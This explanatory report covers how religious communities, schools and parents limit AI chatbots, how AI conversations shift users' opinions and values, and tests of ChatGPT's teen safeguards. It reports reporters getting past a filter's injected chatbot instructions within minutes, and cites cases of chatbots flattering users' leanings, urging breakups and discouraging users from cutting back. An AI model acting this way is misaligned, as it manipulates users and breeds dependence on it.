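Neither experiment covered chatbots, and only some uses of chatbots seem likely to create a trap. A student who gives up a companion chatbot doesn't miss her friends' conversations, because they don't happen there. But if she stops using AI for coursework while her classmates keep using it, her essays may look worse than theirs. A shopkeeper whose competitors use AI to answer customers has a similar problem. The student's classmates could solve her problem by agreeing to stop too, but an agreement within the shopkeeper's community would not bind competitors outside it.

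### Haredi rulings against AI

Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jewish communities have tried for years to limit internet use together. In May 2012, some 40,000 Haredi men filled the New York Mets' baseball stadium to hear rabbis speak against the internet. Keene reports in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* that the leaders first wanted a total ban but soon realised this was impossible and settled for filtering. The rally helped create an industry of "kosher" phones, which filter the internet or have no browser. If every boy in a religious academy carries the same flip phone, none is left out for lacking a smartphone.

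On 4 January 2026, the elders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen academies met in Lakewood, New Jersey, to discuss AI. Hasidic groups are a branch of the Haredi world, and each follows its own rabbinic leader. The elders planned a communal fast and technical steps, such as promoting phones that block AI texting services. One rabbi there feared that people who get used to a chatbot telling them what they want to hear will be unable to handle friction with real people. The leaders also regard the toil of religious study as holy in itself, and they objected that AI lets people skip it.

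The meeting did not bind all Haredim. *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) notes that they have no central authority and that some other Haredi groups mocked the proposed ban. Individual Hasidic groups have issued stricter and more detailed rules for their own members. The table summarises three sets of these rules, beginning with guidelines from Karlin-Stolin that Israel National News reported.

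| Group | What the ruling forbids | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Karlin-Stolin (by July 2025) | Teenagers may not use AI themselves, even with a parent present. Adults may not use it for entertainment. | Parents may ask a question for a teenager and pass on a vetted answer. Adults may look up specific, necessary information. |
| Gur (early 2026) | Nobody may converse with AI on any device, even for work or customer service. | Members may use approved tools that only produce an output, such as an image, under supervision. |
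| Satmar (May 2026) | Members should avoid any device that can reach AI, including kosher phones. | The leader's address named no exceptions. |

Gur's rabbis wrote that many people had found a convenient new friend in AI and become addicted to shallow conversation with it, according to Israel National News. Their rule so targets conversation and leaves some room for other uses of AI. Researchers on companion chatbots would recognize the rabbis' concern.

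### How telephones and work weakened the bans

Web filters don't stop people from reaching a chatbot by telephone. Israel National News' *Rabbis in Lakewood warn of AI addiction* reports that the rabbis were alarmed to learn that people could call AI services from phones with no internet connection. In Israel, a rabbinic committee can block numbers on kosher phones, but the United States has no equivalent. The leader of Satmar told his followers that families could once keep computers and videos out of the home, but that no such solution existed for AI.

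Limiting AI at work is harder than limiting telephones because the pressure to use it comes from outside the community. Keene describes online business as the economic lifeblood of Haredi communities, partly because it lets women work from home, and Haredi leaders told Keene that AI would become unavoidable there. Rabbis can ask every member to abstain, but members would still have to compete with businesses that use AI.

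For *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, a report for the investigative news organisation Shomrim, Spiriton (2026) interviewed David, a 32-year-old from a very conservative Haredi community in Israel. At a recent meeting there, a leading rabbi said that banning the internet was no longer possible and that they could discuss only how much access to allow. Another distinguished between using it to earn a living and using it to shop. David said that nearly everyone he knew consulted ChatGPT, usually through a filter. Several of his friends had removed their stricter filters because these made AI useless for work, so the strict filters ended up protecting them less than looser ones might have.

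Shomrim also tested a computer with the strictest level of filtering, in a centre in Bnei Brak for residents who have no computer at home. The filter works partly by inserting instructions into the chatbot. The reporters got past these instructions in a few minutes and then, posing as troubled young Haredim, discussed sexual orientation, theologies without a supreme being and enlistment in the army with the chatbot. They tested only one computer and were trying to get past the filter, so the test shows that a determined user can do so, but not how many do.

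### Whether Haredi limits reduce use, and whether they reduce harm

Surveys differ widely on compliance. In an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least weekly, and two-thirds asked it questions about Jewish law. The figures appear in NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Times of Israel story. People who already used AI may have been much more likely to respond.

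Older limits on internet use seem to have had a large effect. *Utilizing information communication technologies (ICTs) during the process of disaffiliating* (David and Shomron, 2025) cites a representative survey of ultra-Orthodox Israelis in which 47.4% had internet access at home and 12.6% used social media. Among all Israelis, the figures were 90% and 83%. Some of the gap could come from people hiding their use, since admitting it can be risky. In August 2026, the Israeli judge Yitzchak Amit said that many Haredim carry a kosher phone for show and a smartphone for use. The Yeshiva World's *“Arrogance:” Shas Party Slams Justice Amit Over Remarks About Kosher Phones* reports that the Haredi party Shas called this arrogant, and that a commentator said the second phones were often filtered too. Neither Amit nor his critics gave figures.

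Even perfect compliance would not show that the limits prevent harm. Nobody appears to have compared loneliness, dependence or manipulation between Haredim who follow the rulings and those who don't. Comparing Haredim with secular Israelis would help little, because the two groups also differ in family size, work and religious practice.

One story suggests that chatbots can appeal to people even in a close-knit community. Binyamin Chuta, a Haredi rabbi who opposes AI, told Shomrim about a man whose wife had not spoken to him for four months. He discovered that she was having heart-to-heart conversations with an AI system instead. The story is second-hand, and the marriage may have been in trouble already. But the people around her had strong views about her duties as a wife, and she may have thought that only a chatbot would listen without judging her.

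### How Amish churches decide about a device

Amish churches face the same pressure from work, but they usually argue about particular devices. Each local church has an *Ordnung*, a set of rules for its members. Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* draws on three years of research and interviews with about 30 influential Amish people. According to Ems, decisions grow out of many public and private conversations in which bishops, ministers and deacons find out how members feel about a device and try to sway opinion for or against it. These leaders care more about what the device would do to the community than about how it works.

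The "black-box phone" shows how this can lead to a compromise. In one settlement, about 100 construction crews left home every day and needed to make calls. Many people had already bought mobile phones, and several ministers worried that private text messages could help people conduct affairs and that smartphones would tempt them to look at pornography. The settlement's solution was a landline phone with an attachment that connects it to the mobile network, powered from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It can't send texts or open web pages. It is awkward to carry, the crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the call.

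A furniture maker named Daniel found a similar compromise when his customers moved their orders online. He uses a service that turns emails into faxes. The service is slow, but it lets him keep customers who would never have given up email for his sake.

Compliance is uneven here too. Ems often met people who owned a mobile phone against their church's rules, and one minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account. Ems sees this as freedom to adapt the rules rather than hypocrisy, and a flexible rule may well last longer. But most of the interviewees were leaders, who have reason to describe the system favourably, and a member who has quarrelled with the minister might find the same rule less flexible.

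### Chatbots on an Amish flip phone

Lewis Wengerd, a 21-year-old Amish man in Ohio whose church bans smartphones, needed to research an excavating machine for his employer, so he called ChatGPT's telephone number on his flip phone. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*, which summarises a New York Magazine article, also describes a husband who used ChatGPT to help write a love letter to his wife, who noticed.

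Such use is probably still rare. Marcus Yoder of the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County, Ohio, have web access, and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000, that means fewer than 2,000 people. The estimate is one man's judgment, and it leaves out people without web access who telephone instead, as Wengerd did.

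The crews could telephone a chatbot from a black-box phone, but a workmate in the truck would overhear. That could discourage long, intimate conversations, such as a confession of love, without preventing practical ones, such as a question about an excavator. Gur's rabbis tried to achieve something close to this by decree. The lack of privacy would also discourage a man from asking about a problem he was ashamed of. No study has measured whether Amish limits reduce isolation or dependence on AI.

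### School districts and parents

On 2 September 2026, New York City announced that pupils up to eighth grade (when they are usually 13 or 14) could not use generative AI at school that year. The rule affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the total (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). It exempts some pupils who need the technology to follow lessons, such as those in special education. High schools may try a few approved tools, but no pupil may use a companion chatbot. Los Angeles suspended AI use on district-owned devices for all its pupils.

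A district can enforce such a rule on its own equipment by switching off AI features, as New York planned to do for about 38 products. But it can't control pupils' own phones at home, so the rule wouldn't stop a teenager from talking to ChatGPT at night.

The limits may not last, either. The New York and Los Angeles school districts both blocked ChatGPT soon after it appeared. But within months, New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it and Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

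These districts are far too large to be close-knit communities, and the new rules came from officials. Parents' groups had pressed for a moratorium, but the president of the National Parents Union complained that parents "were promised a voice and got a policy handed to them". Ostrom's research on shared resources suggests that people keep rules better when they help to make them. The schools may also face the same problem as the shopkeeper. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education non-profit Digital Promise, objected that richer children will learn to use AI at home and poorer ones will fall behind.

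Parents can also make agreements among themselves. In the American pledge Wait Until 8th, families promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, and the promise takes effect once ten families in the same grade have signed. The threshold directly addresses the trap. Suppose 16 of the 24 families in a class would wait if at least nine others did, but none would wait alone. All 24 children may get smartphones if there is no pledge, whereas with a pledge 16 go without, and each of them has 15 classmates who also don't have one.

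No trial appears to have tested whether these pledges reduce loneliness or chatbot use. Families who sign probably differ in other ways from those who don't, and a child without a smartphone can still open a chatbot on a laptop.

### What school phone bans changed

The evidence on school phone bans is far better, and it shows how much a rule can change behaviour without changing much else. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) studied American schools where pupils lock their phones in magnetic pouches for the day. It compared them with similar schools that had not adopted pouches, using a difference-in-differences design. Yondr, which makes the pouches, supplied some of the data, but the researchers had published their analysis plan in advance.

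| Outcome | Change after a school adopted pouches |
|---|---|
| Phone location signals on campus in school hours | About 30% fewer by the third year |
| Pupils using phones in class for personal reasons, according to teachers | From 61% to 13% |
| Suspensions | About 16% more in the first year, fading later |
| Pupils' well-being | 0.2 standard deviations lower in the first year, 0.16 higher by the second year after adoption |
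| Test scores | Close to zero on average |
| Attendance, attention in class and online bullying | Little or no improvement |

The first two rows cover compliance. Some pupils broke the pouches or handed in decoy phones, but phone use still fell a great deal. The remaining rows cover benefits and harms. The most encouraging result is the later rise in well-being, but it is uncertain because only schools that adopted pouches early have results for later years, and those schools may differ from the rest.

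A second national study, by researchers at Harvard, Dartmouth and the testing company NWEA, found gains of about 0.01 standard deviations a year in reading and maths. The researchers equate this with one or two extra weeks of school, according to Chalkbeat's *Putting cell phones in Yondr pouches might yield an extra week* (2026). If those gains accumulated, they would average about 0.02 over three years, but the results of the first study, by Allcott and colleagues, rule out an average gain above 0.008. The studies used different schools. According to Texas Public Radio's *Do school cellphone bans work?* (2026), the second covered 844 schools that used both the pouches and NWEA's tests, while the first averaged results from several thousand. Thomas Dee, who worked on the first study, called the new estimates small and sensitive.

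Research from other countries is just as mixed. Allcott and colleagues cite studies that found higher test scores after phone bans in England, no academic effect in Sweden, and less bullying and fewer mental health consultations in Norway. A British study found that bans did not reduce pupils' overall screen time, according to Engadget's *A study shows that cellphone bans didn't improve US students' test scores*. Pupils may have used their phones more after school. A ban on classroom AI could likewise move some chatbot use to the evening, when fewer people are around to notice it.

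Enforcing a limit can also do harm, and the people harmed may not be those who benefit most. In a large Florida school district, David Figlio and Umut Özek found that suspensions rose in the first year of a phone ban, especially among Black boys, and that test scores rose modestly in the second. The gains were larger for White pupils than for Black pupils, according to Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch* (2025).

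### When the community is what isolates

Unlike in the cases so far, the chatbot was closer to a protector and the community closer to a danger for Malki, a 21-year-old Israeli woman who told Shomrim her story. She grew up in an insular Hasidic community where people taught her that the outside world was monstrous. She had begun to think about leaving when her parents tried to marry her off quickly. She was afraid to contact the organisations that help people leave, because she had grown up hearing that they were monsters too.

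Malki asked an AI system about jobs, the psychological effects of having a large family, and how to tell her parents she was leaving. She felt less alone, and she left about a year before the interview. She can't imagine having done it without AI. A working filter would have blocked the only source of advice she dared to consult.

Her story challenges the assumption that other people protect someone from isolation and manipulation. She had plenty of company but could not tell anyone what she was thinking. If her teachers used falsehoods to scare her out of considering leaving, they manipulated her in the same sense as a chatbot that invents statistics.

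David and Shomron's interviews with 23 other people who left Haredi communities support parts of her account. All had secretly used forbidden media while still inside, such as a hidden radio or an internet shop. They feared that discovery would lead to expulsion from school, worse marriage prospects or ostracism. At first, the secret listening and reading made life in the community easier to bear, and some stayed for years. Later it made them want something else. Since everyone in the study had left, it can't show how many people use forbidden media and happily remain.

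The same interviews suggest that strict limits can make people easier to manipulate later. Interviewees said they had trusted almost anything written, especially by someone with a title such as "Dr". After leaving, several made serious mistakes, and some fell victim to online scams or hacking before they learned to be suspicious. People who have never had to question what they read on a website may also be badly prepared for a persuasive chatbot.

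That also applies to Malki's adviser. In one of Shomrim's test conversations, an invented student said that the Haredi exemption from military service felt immoral to him. The chatbot replied that Jewish law was clear and that everyone must serve. Many rabbis dispute this, so the answer hid a real disagreement while matching the student's leaning. Chuta complains that AI lists every opinion and lets people choose the easiest, but a list would have been better here. Malki may have received fairer answers, but someone with nobody else to ask has little way to find out.

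Harsh enforcement makes it even harder to find a human adviser. According to Israel National News, the leader of Satmar said that anyone who knows of another person with a connection to AI must report it to the institution immediately, and that those who stay silent bear the sin. Someone absorbed in a chatbot then can't safely talk to a friend who has noticed, because the friend is obliged to report them. By contrast, the Human Line Project's moderators tell members who have relapsed that they can come back.

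### What free exit and open dissent change

Many members would say they don't need rescuing. Shas defended kosher phones as part of every community's right to live according to its beliefs. A Haredi leader told Keene that two Jews who study or talk together connect the divine sparks within them, and that replacing one of them with a machine would be sterile. Someone who believes this does not experience the ban mainly as a loss.

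The social media experiment strengthens the reply. A student can delete TikTok on her own, but she can't have a campus without TikTok unless others agree. A community that limits AI may likewise offer its members something they couldn't get by choosing individually. However, 40% of the TikTok users in that experiment would not have paid anything for everyone to leave, so a rule that helps the majority can still take something valuable from everyone else.

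The strength of this reply depends on how easily people can leave. Suppose that 70 of a community's 100 adults value its way of life and 30 would rather live elsewhere. If leaving is easy, all 30 go, and those who remain have shown that they want to stay. If leaving means losing their family and livelihood, perhaps only five go. An outsider would see 95% of members staying, although 25 of those 95 would rather live elsewhere.

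By that standard, people in some of these communities are far from free to leave. Those who leave Haredi life often lose their family ties and lack the skills they need for work. Ems, who is sympathetic to the Amish, writes that shunning can devastate people whom a church excommunicates. A community could keep its limits on AI and still make leaving easier by teaching skills that are useful elsewhere and letting families stay in touch with members who leave.

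Open dissent matters to the people who stay. Members who can't criticise a rule also can't find out how many others dislike it, just as the landlords each misjudged what other landlords would accept. The rabbi who told David's community that a total ban was impossible helped change the discussion from whether to use the internet to how to use it. Ordinary members may be less free to speak than a rabbi. Even the Haredi leader who defended the case against AI would talk to Keene only anonymously, because appearing in a non-Haredi publication could damage his relationships.

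The freedom to leave a community does little for a fourteen-year-old, who can't move out even if the rules allow it. A pupil in New York can at least use AI at home if her parents let her, and they can vote against the mayor. A girl in the Karlin-Stolin community is supposed to ask AI questions through her parents, which doesn't help if her question is about them. She needs an adult outside the household, such as an aunt or a doctor, who can listen without having to report her.

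## Does belonging to a community keep people's values from drifting?

Haredi rabbis and Amish ministers limit technology partly because they expect it to change what their members care about. A community might also hold its members' values steady without banning anything, because members keep talking to people who share them. But the few studies that have looked for value drift inside a community are tiny and date from before chatbots were common. A 2026 experiment suggests that AI agents that join a group can change its shared conventions.

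### Telling drift apart from learning

The same drop in a person's score on a values questionnaire can have different causes. Suppose a librarian promises at 25 to give a tenth of her salary to charity. By 30, after years of discussing her spending with a chatbot, she gives almost nothing and rates helping strangers as less important than she used to. She may have learned something, for example that her charity did little good. She may be conforming to new colleagues who think giving is showing off, and saying what they want to hear. Or she may have lost a value without ever deciding to give it up.

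Follow-up questions can help tell these explanations apart. If she has learned something, she should be able to say what, and she might start giving again if someone showed her a better charity. If she is conforming, she may answer differently when she is anonymous. Loss is harder to confirm because its main sign is that neither other explanation fits.

A workable test is to show her how the change happened and ask whether she approves of it. She might see from her old conversations that the chatbot praised every purchase and never mentioned her promise. If she wishes someone had pointed this out, her values probably drifted. If she says she had been giving out of guilt and is glad to have stopped, she has changed her mind.

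The test's first weakness is that the librarian judges by her new values. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that *transformative experiences*, such as becoming a parent, can change what people value in ways they could not have foreseen. Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, proposes that people choose by weighing the values of their past, present and expected future selves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies both ideas to AI assistants. But under Pettigrew's proposal, the librarian would still have to decide how much weight to give the values she held at 25, and her answer could depend on which self's values she uses to decide.

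People also readily endorse what an AI system has written for them. In an experiment reported in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI-generated version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Some of them may have been right, but others may have adopted an opinion because it was well put, and it's impossible to tell which from their approval alone.

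Finally, she may reject an accurate account of how she changed. The people interviewed for *Reactive Writers* (2026) felt in control of their writing even when they accepted suggestions from an opinionated AI assistant. Someone who felt in control may not believe that the assistant influenced her.

### How AI use shifts opinions, judgements and values

One early experiment on writing with an opinionated assistant used GPT-3, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the others had an assistant that the researchers set up to favour one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote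 unaided. The assistant that was critical of social media shifted opinion by a similar amount in the other direction.

Few people noticed the slant. Of those whose view the assistant contradicted, 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% of those whose view it matched. Slant may therefore be hardest to notice when an assistant exaggerates what someone already believes.

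Newer experiments found larger shifts. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports on two from March 2026, which together had more than 2,500 participants. The team included one of the 2023 researchers. Participants wrote essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Those with a biased AI assistant moved almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale, and even people who accepted none of its suggestions moved. A disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes did not protect them.

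All these experiments measured opinions, which can change while a person's values stay the same. Someone might stop supporting the death penalty because she now doubts that it deters murder, but still care about justice and human life as much as before. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment on perception, which is even further from values. People judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and they changed their answer about a third of the time when a biased AI disagreed with them.

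In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later.

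The result is harder to interpret because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. When people rate something twice, very high and very low ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway, because they are partly due to chance. The unchanged average in the comparison condition doesn't rule this out, since high ratings that fell could have cancelled out low ratings that rose. The researchers report that a separate analysis excluded this explanation. However, they measured only judgements of particular acts, not whether fairness or loyalty had become less important to anyone.

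In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values directly. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Before writing about the second dilemma, three-quarters of the participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value.

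After each dilemma, participants filled in part of a standard values questionnaire, rating how much they resembled people with various goals on a scale from 1 to 6. The main score was:

personal focus = average rating of 7 items on independence, enjoyment and success − average rating of 10 items on security, tradition and concern for others

The effect of a conversation is the change in this score among people who talked to a chatbot, minus the change among those who only read the summary. It was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. People mainly came to rate personal success more highly, and their ratings of concern for others hardly fell. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra thinking time may explain some of the shift. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with AI, the effect had shrunk to between −0.06 and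 0.08 points and was no longer statistically significant.

| Experiment | Participants | What it measured | Shift | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | 1,506 | One opinion | About 0.2 standard deviations | Not measured |
| March 2026 experiments reported by Science News | Over 2,500 | Opinions on social issues | Almost 0.5 points out of 5 | Not reported |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | 53 | Moral judgements of particular acts | 0.5 to 1.3 points out of 9 | Still present after two weeks |
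| Rahman and colleagues | 200 | Priorities among values | 0.3 to 0.4 points out of 6 | Gone by the next task |

The only one of these experiments that measured values found a change that lasted minutes, which is too short to count as drift. It could still matter if the librarian decides how much to give straight after talking to a chatbot, because her values might return to normal an hour later, after the money was spent. Nobody has yet measured whether hundreds of such brief shifts add up to a lasting one.

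### Asking a chatbot who is right

Real conversations show how often people hand moral questions to a chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to actions that don't fit their values, or to value judgements that are not really their own, as when a user keeps asking whether she is a good person and accepts the answer.

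Severe cases of this kind occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Milder cases were more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three problems. In some of these, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. Users almost always asked for these judgments and seldom disputed them.

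These figures describe opportunities for harm, so the researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret. In about one in 5,500 conversations, they found that a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then complaining that "it wasn't me". They found no case in which a user's value judgements had clearly become inauthentic. That is little reassurance, because a user would have had to notice the change and mention it in the same conversation. Value drift takes months, and people who have drifted may never regret it.

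Users' approval is not a reliable sign that a conversation was harmless, since they gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least a moderate potential for harm. Having support from other people also did not always prevent reliance on Claude. Most users who seemed to depend on Claude heavily appeared to have at least some support from others, although some had dismissed that support as useless.

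### Whether effective altruists keep their values

Effective altruists, members of a movement committed to doing the most good, have discussed value drift for years, usually meaning drift away from altruism. *Empirical data on value drift* (2018) covers 38 acquaintances from Savoie's first year in the movement. Each had been a member for at least six months and had done something for the movement.

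Sixteen of the 38 people had made altruism central to their lives, which Savoie compared to giving away half of one's income. Five years later, it was still central for nine of them. The other 22 had started with a lower commitment, comparable to giving 10%, and eight of them kept it up. In total, 21 people, or 55%, had become noticeably less involved. The rate was 44% in the more committed group and 64% in the other, but with so few people, chance could easily produce that difference. Savoie also left out some people after losing touch with them, and they may have been the most likely to drift.

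Several readers objected that the count measured involvement rather than values. Someone who moves to a city without a local group might do less while caring just as much. One parent said other members had wrongly assumed a loss of interest after the birth of a baby. The parent worried that people misjudged in this way would stop hearing about opportunities and so contribute less. A community that watches for drift can therefore push out people whose values haven't changed.

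For *A Qualitative Analysis of Value Drift in EA* (2020), Marisa Jurczyk interviewed 18 effective altruists about what keeps them committed. Fifteen said that losing their connection with the community, such as by moving away or falling out with other members, would cause them to stop being effective altruists. Three felt that their values had already drifted. One blamed a conflict with other members, another burnout, and the third both burnout and leaving a city with an active group.

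The 15 answers are the best evidence here that a community keeps values stable, but they are predictions about a situation most of those people had not faced. The answers may also reflect conformity, since someone who would stop caring about distant strangers when her friends moved away may have been conforming to those friends all along. The librarian would be more likely to keep her promise in such a group, but whether she kept it might depend on the group as much as on her.

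The larger problem is that people who drift also leave. Jurczyk tried to reach them by asking interviewees to suggest people who had withdrawn from the movement. Only two agreed to an interview, and both were still substantially involved. The page about Jurczyk's thesis, *Value Drift in the Effective Altruism Movement*, recommends that future researchers interview people who have left and develop numerical measures of drift.

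Surveying only a community's current members can greatly understate drift. Suppose that 40 of a community's 100 members lose their altruistic values over five years, as do 40 of 100 similar people outside it. Thirty of those 40 members then leave. A survey of the remaining 70 members would find that ten had drifted, or 14%, compared with 40% of the outsiders. The community would seem to have prevented almost two-thirds of drift, although it had prevented none.

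Estimates of how many people stay committed can be wrong even when they start from a complete list of founders. One reader of Savoie's article looked up the 17 people who had started the Centre for Effective Altruism and estimated that about 75% were still highly dedicated six and a half years later. But the reader had found no information about four of them, one of whom later returned to work at the Centre. Another founder, whom the reader had listed as running a local group, later largely stopped identifying with the movement.

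Members of religious communities often stay for life, but staying doesn't prove that their values have held steady either. David and Shomron interviewed people who had secretly used forbidden media while they would still have been counted as Haredim. Someone may also leave a community because it has changed and she wants to keep the values she joined with, so leaving doesn't prove that her values have drifted.

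### AI agents inside a group

Communities can keep values steady only if their norms stay stable. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested what happens to a group's shared conventions when some members are AI agents. Groups of 24 players described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, the researchers paired the players at random, and each wrote one sentence. The players then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more money for higher scores, so they had a reason to settle on the same description.

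The players knew that some partners might be AI agents but not how many. The researchers varied the number from none to 18. They measured agreement as the average similarity of the sentences in the last round, where a score of 1 would mean that all the sentences had the same meaning.

| AI agents | People | Final agreement | Who moved further towards the other side's early descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
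| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | Agents, though not significantly |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | People |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | People |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | People |

A few agents seemed to help people agree on a description of their own. With more agents, the group agreed less, and with 18 it agreed strongly again but adopted the agents' way of describing things. The group with three agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Measuring only how well the two groups agreed would not have shown this change.

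The agents could disrupt agreement without good arguments or a plan. They all ran on the same model, so they described the shape in similar ways from the start, and they changed their descriptions less than people did. A person who met several of them in a row would keep hearing much the same sentence. When the researchers used a smaller model that was less consistent from round to round, eight agents no longer disrupted agreement.

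After the game, people looked at sentences from nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. In the groups with up to 12 agents, people were less willing if they thought the partner was an AI. With 18 agents, they were more willing if they thought so. But people in the 18-agent group also agreed less with their group's final description than people in the three-agent group did, so they seem to have gone along with a convention that they didn't much like.

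The evidence for this is limited. Judging by the participant numbers, each row of the table describes a single group. The last group had only six people, and a different six might have held out. The statistical tests compare players within these groups, who had influenced one another for 40 rounds, so they can't show how much another group with the same number of agents would differ. All the human players came from Chinese universities, wrote in English and described the same shape. They had no reason to care whether it was a rabbit or a set of triangles, and they earned money by agreeing. People might defend a belief about honesty or charity far more stubbornly.

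### When a whole group moves together

The experiment matters for community safeguards because friends usually detect a change in someone by comparing her with others. Suppose the librarian belongs to a circle of ten friends who all rate the importance of helping strangers at 8 out of 10. If she alone falls to 5 because of a chatbot, somebody will probably say something. If all ten use similar chatbots and fall to 5 together, nobody will stand out, and the friends may take their agreement as a sign that their values are sound. They might even disapprove of a newcomer who rates helping strangers at 8, and pressure her to come down to 5.

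Friends' values might drift in the same direction even if they use different chatbots. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all shifted people's priorities in nearly the same direction. Participants did not become noticeably more alike in which values they ranked highest, so a group can shift together and still have its usual range of disagreements. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) argues that in small groups, people whose thinking has drifted through AI use can also influence others who don't use it. This argument is theoretical, and the experiments on values have not followed any real group of friends.

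A group is more likely to notice that its values have drifted if it compares them with something other than its current opinions. The librarian and her friends could each write down what they care about and why, then reread it every year. They could also answer questions anonymously, since people may go along with a view they don't fully share. The people who played with 18 agents adopted a description during the game that they later said they didn't fully agree with. A friend who has lived abroad for a few years might also notice a change that the others had missed, provided she hasn't been talking to the same chatbots.

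Savoie goes further and recommends commitments that are hard to reverse, such as paying money into a fund that can give it only to charity. This would keep the librarian's donations going even if the whole circle lost interest, but it would also bind her if she changed her mind for good reasons. Her letter from five years ago is more flexible, because she can see from it that she has changed and then decide whether she was right at 25.

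## How do community practices compare with technical and legal defences?

Community practices need someone to start them and keep them going. An AI company can change a chatbot for all its users at once, and a government can require every company to do so. Technical and legal defences can therefore reach people who have no friend or group to protect them. But researchers have tested few of these defences on real users, and some of the best-known safety features often fail to appear when they should.

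### Whether ChatGPT's safety features work

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, settings that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that seem to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down, and receive alerts about dangerous conversations. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, parents can't read the chats.

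The most detailed independent test is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Common Sense Media is an American watchdog group that wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safer. Its testers had tried ChatGPT on teenage accounts that summer and repeated the same prompts after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in total.

| Feature | What the testers found |
|---|---|
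| Alerts to parents | None from more than a dozen new accounts, and four from weeks of testing on two others |
| Break reminders | Two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages |
| Quiet Hours | Worked, unless the teenager changed the time zone on the device |
| Less friend-like replies | Mostly the same as before the launch |
| Crisis hotlines | Named in 23% of the replies that called for crisis help, down from 33% |
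| Detecting teenagers on adult accounts | Never happened, even when testers said they were 13 |

On the new accounts, testers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. OpenAI responded that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. Some, but not all, of the test accounts were still within that period. Of the four alerts that arrived, two came within an hour and one came three days after the first serious disclosure. Common Sense Media found that mental health apps designed for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes, so faster alerts are possible.

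The comparison of results before and after the launch is less certain. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the new settings may not explain the differences.

Quiet Hours could stop most conversations like the 2 a.m. one the boy in the documentary described, but only if someone switches the feature on. If no parent has linked the accounts, the teenager has to do it. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky write that parental controls on social media don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them, and they ask how many families have linked their accounts. The Pew survey suggests that many parents are unaware their teenagers use chatbots, so some may not know they have accounts to link.

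The friend-like replies can weaken the influence of real friends. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, the chatbot acknowledged the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It gave the same answer before and after the launch. ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when testers described a risk from another person, but rarely did so when the risk was their attachment to ChatGPT.

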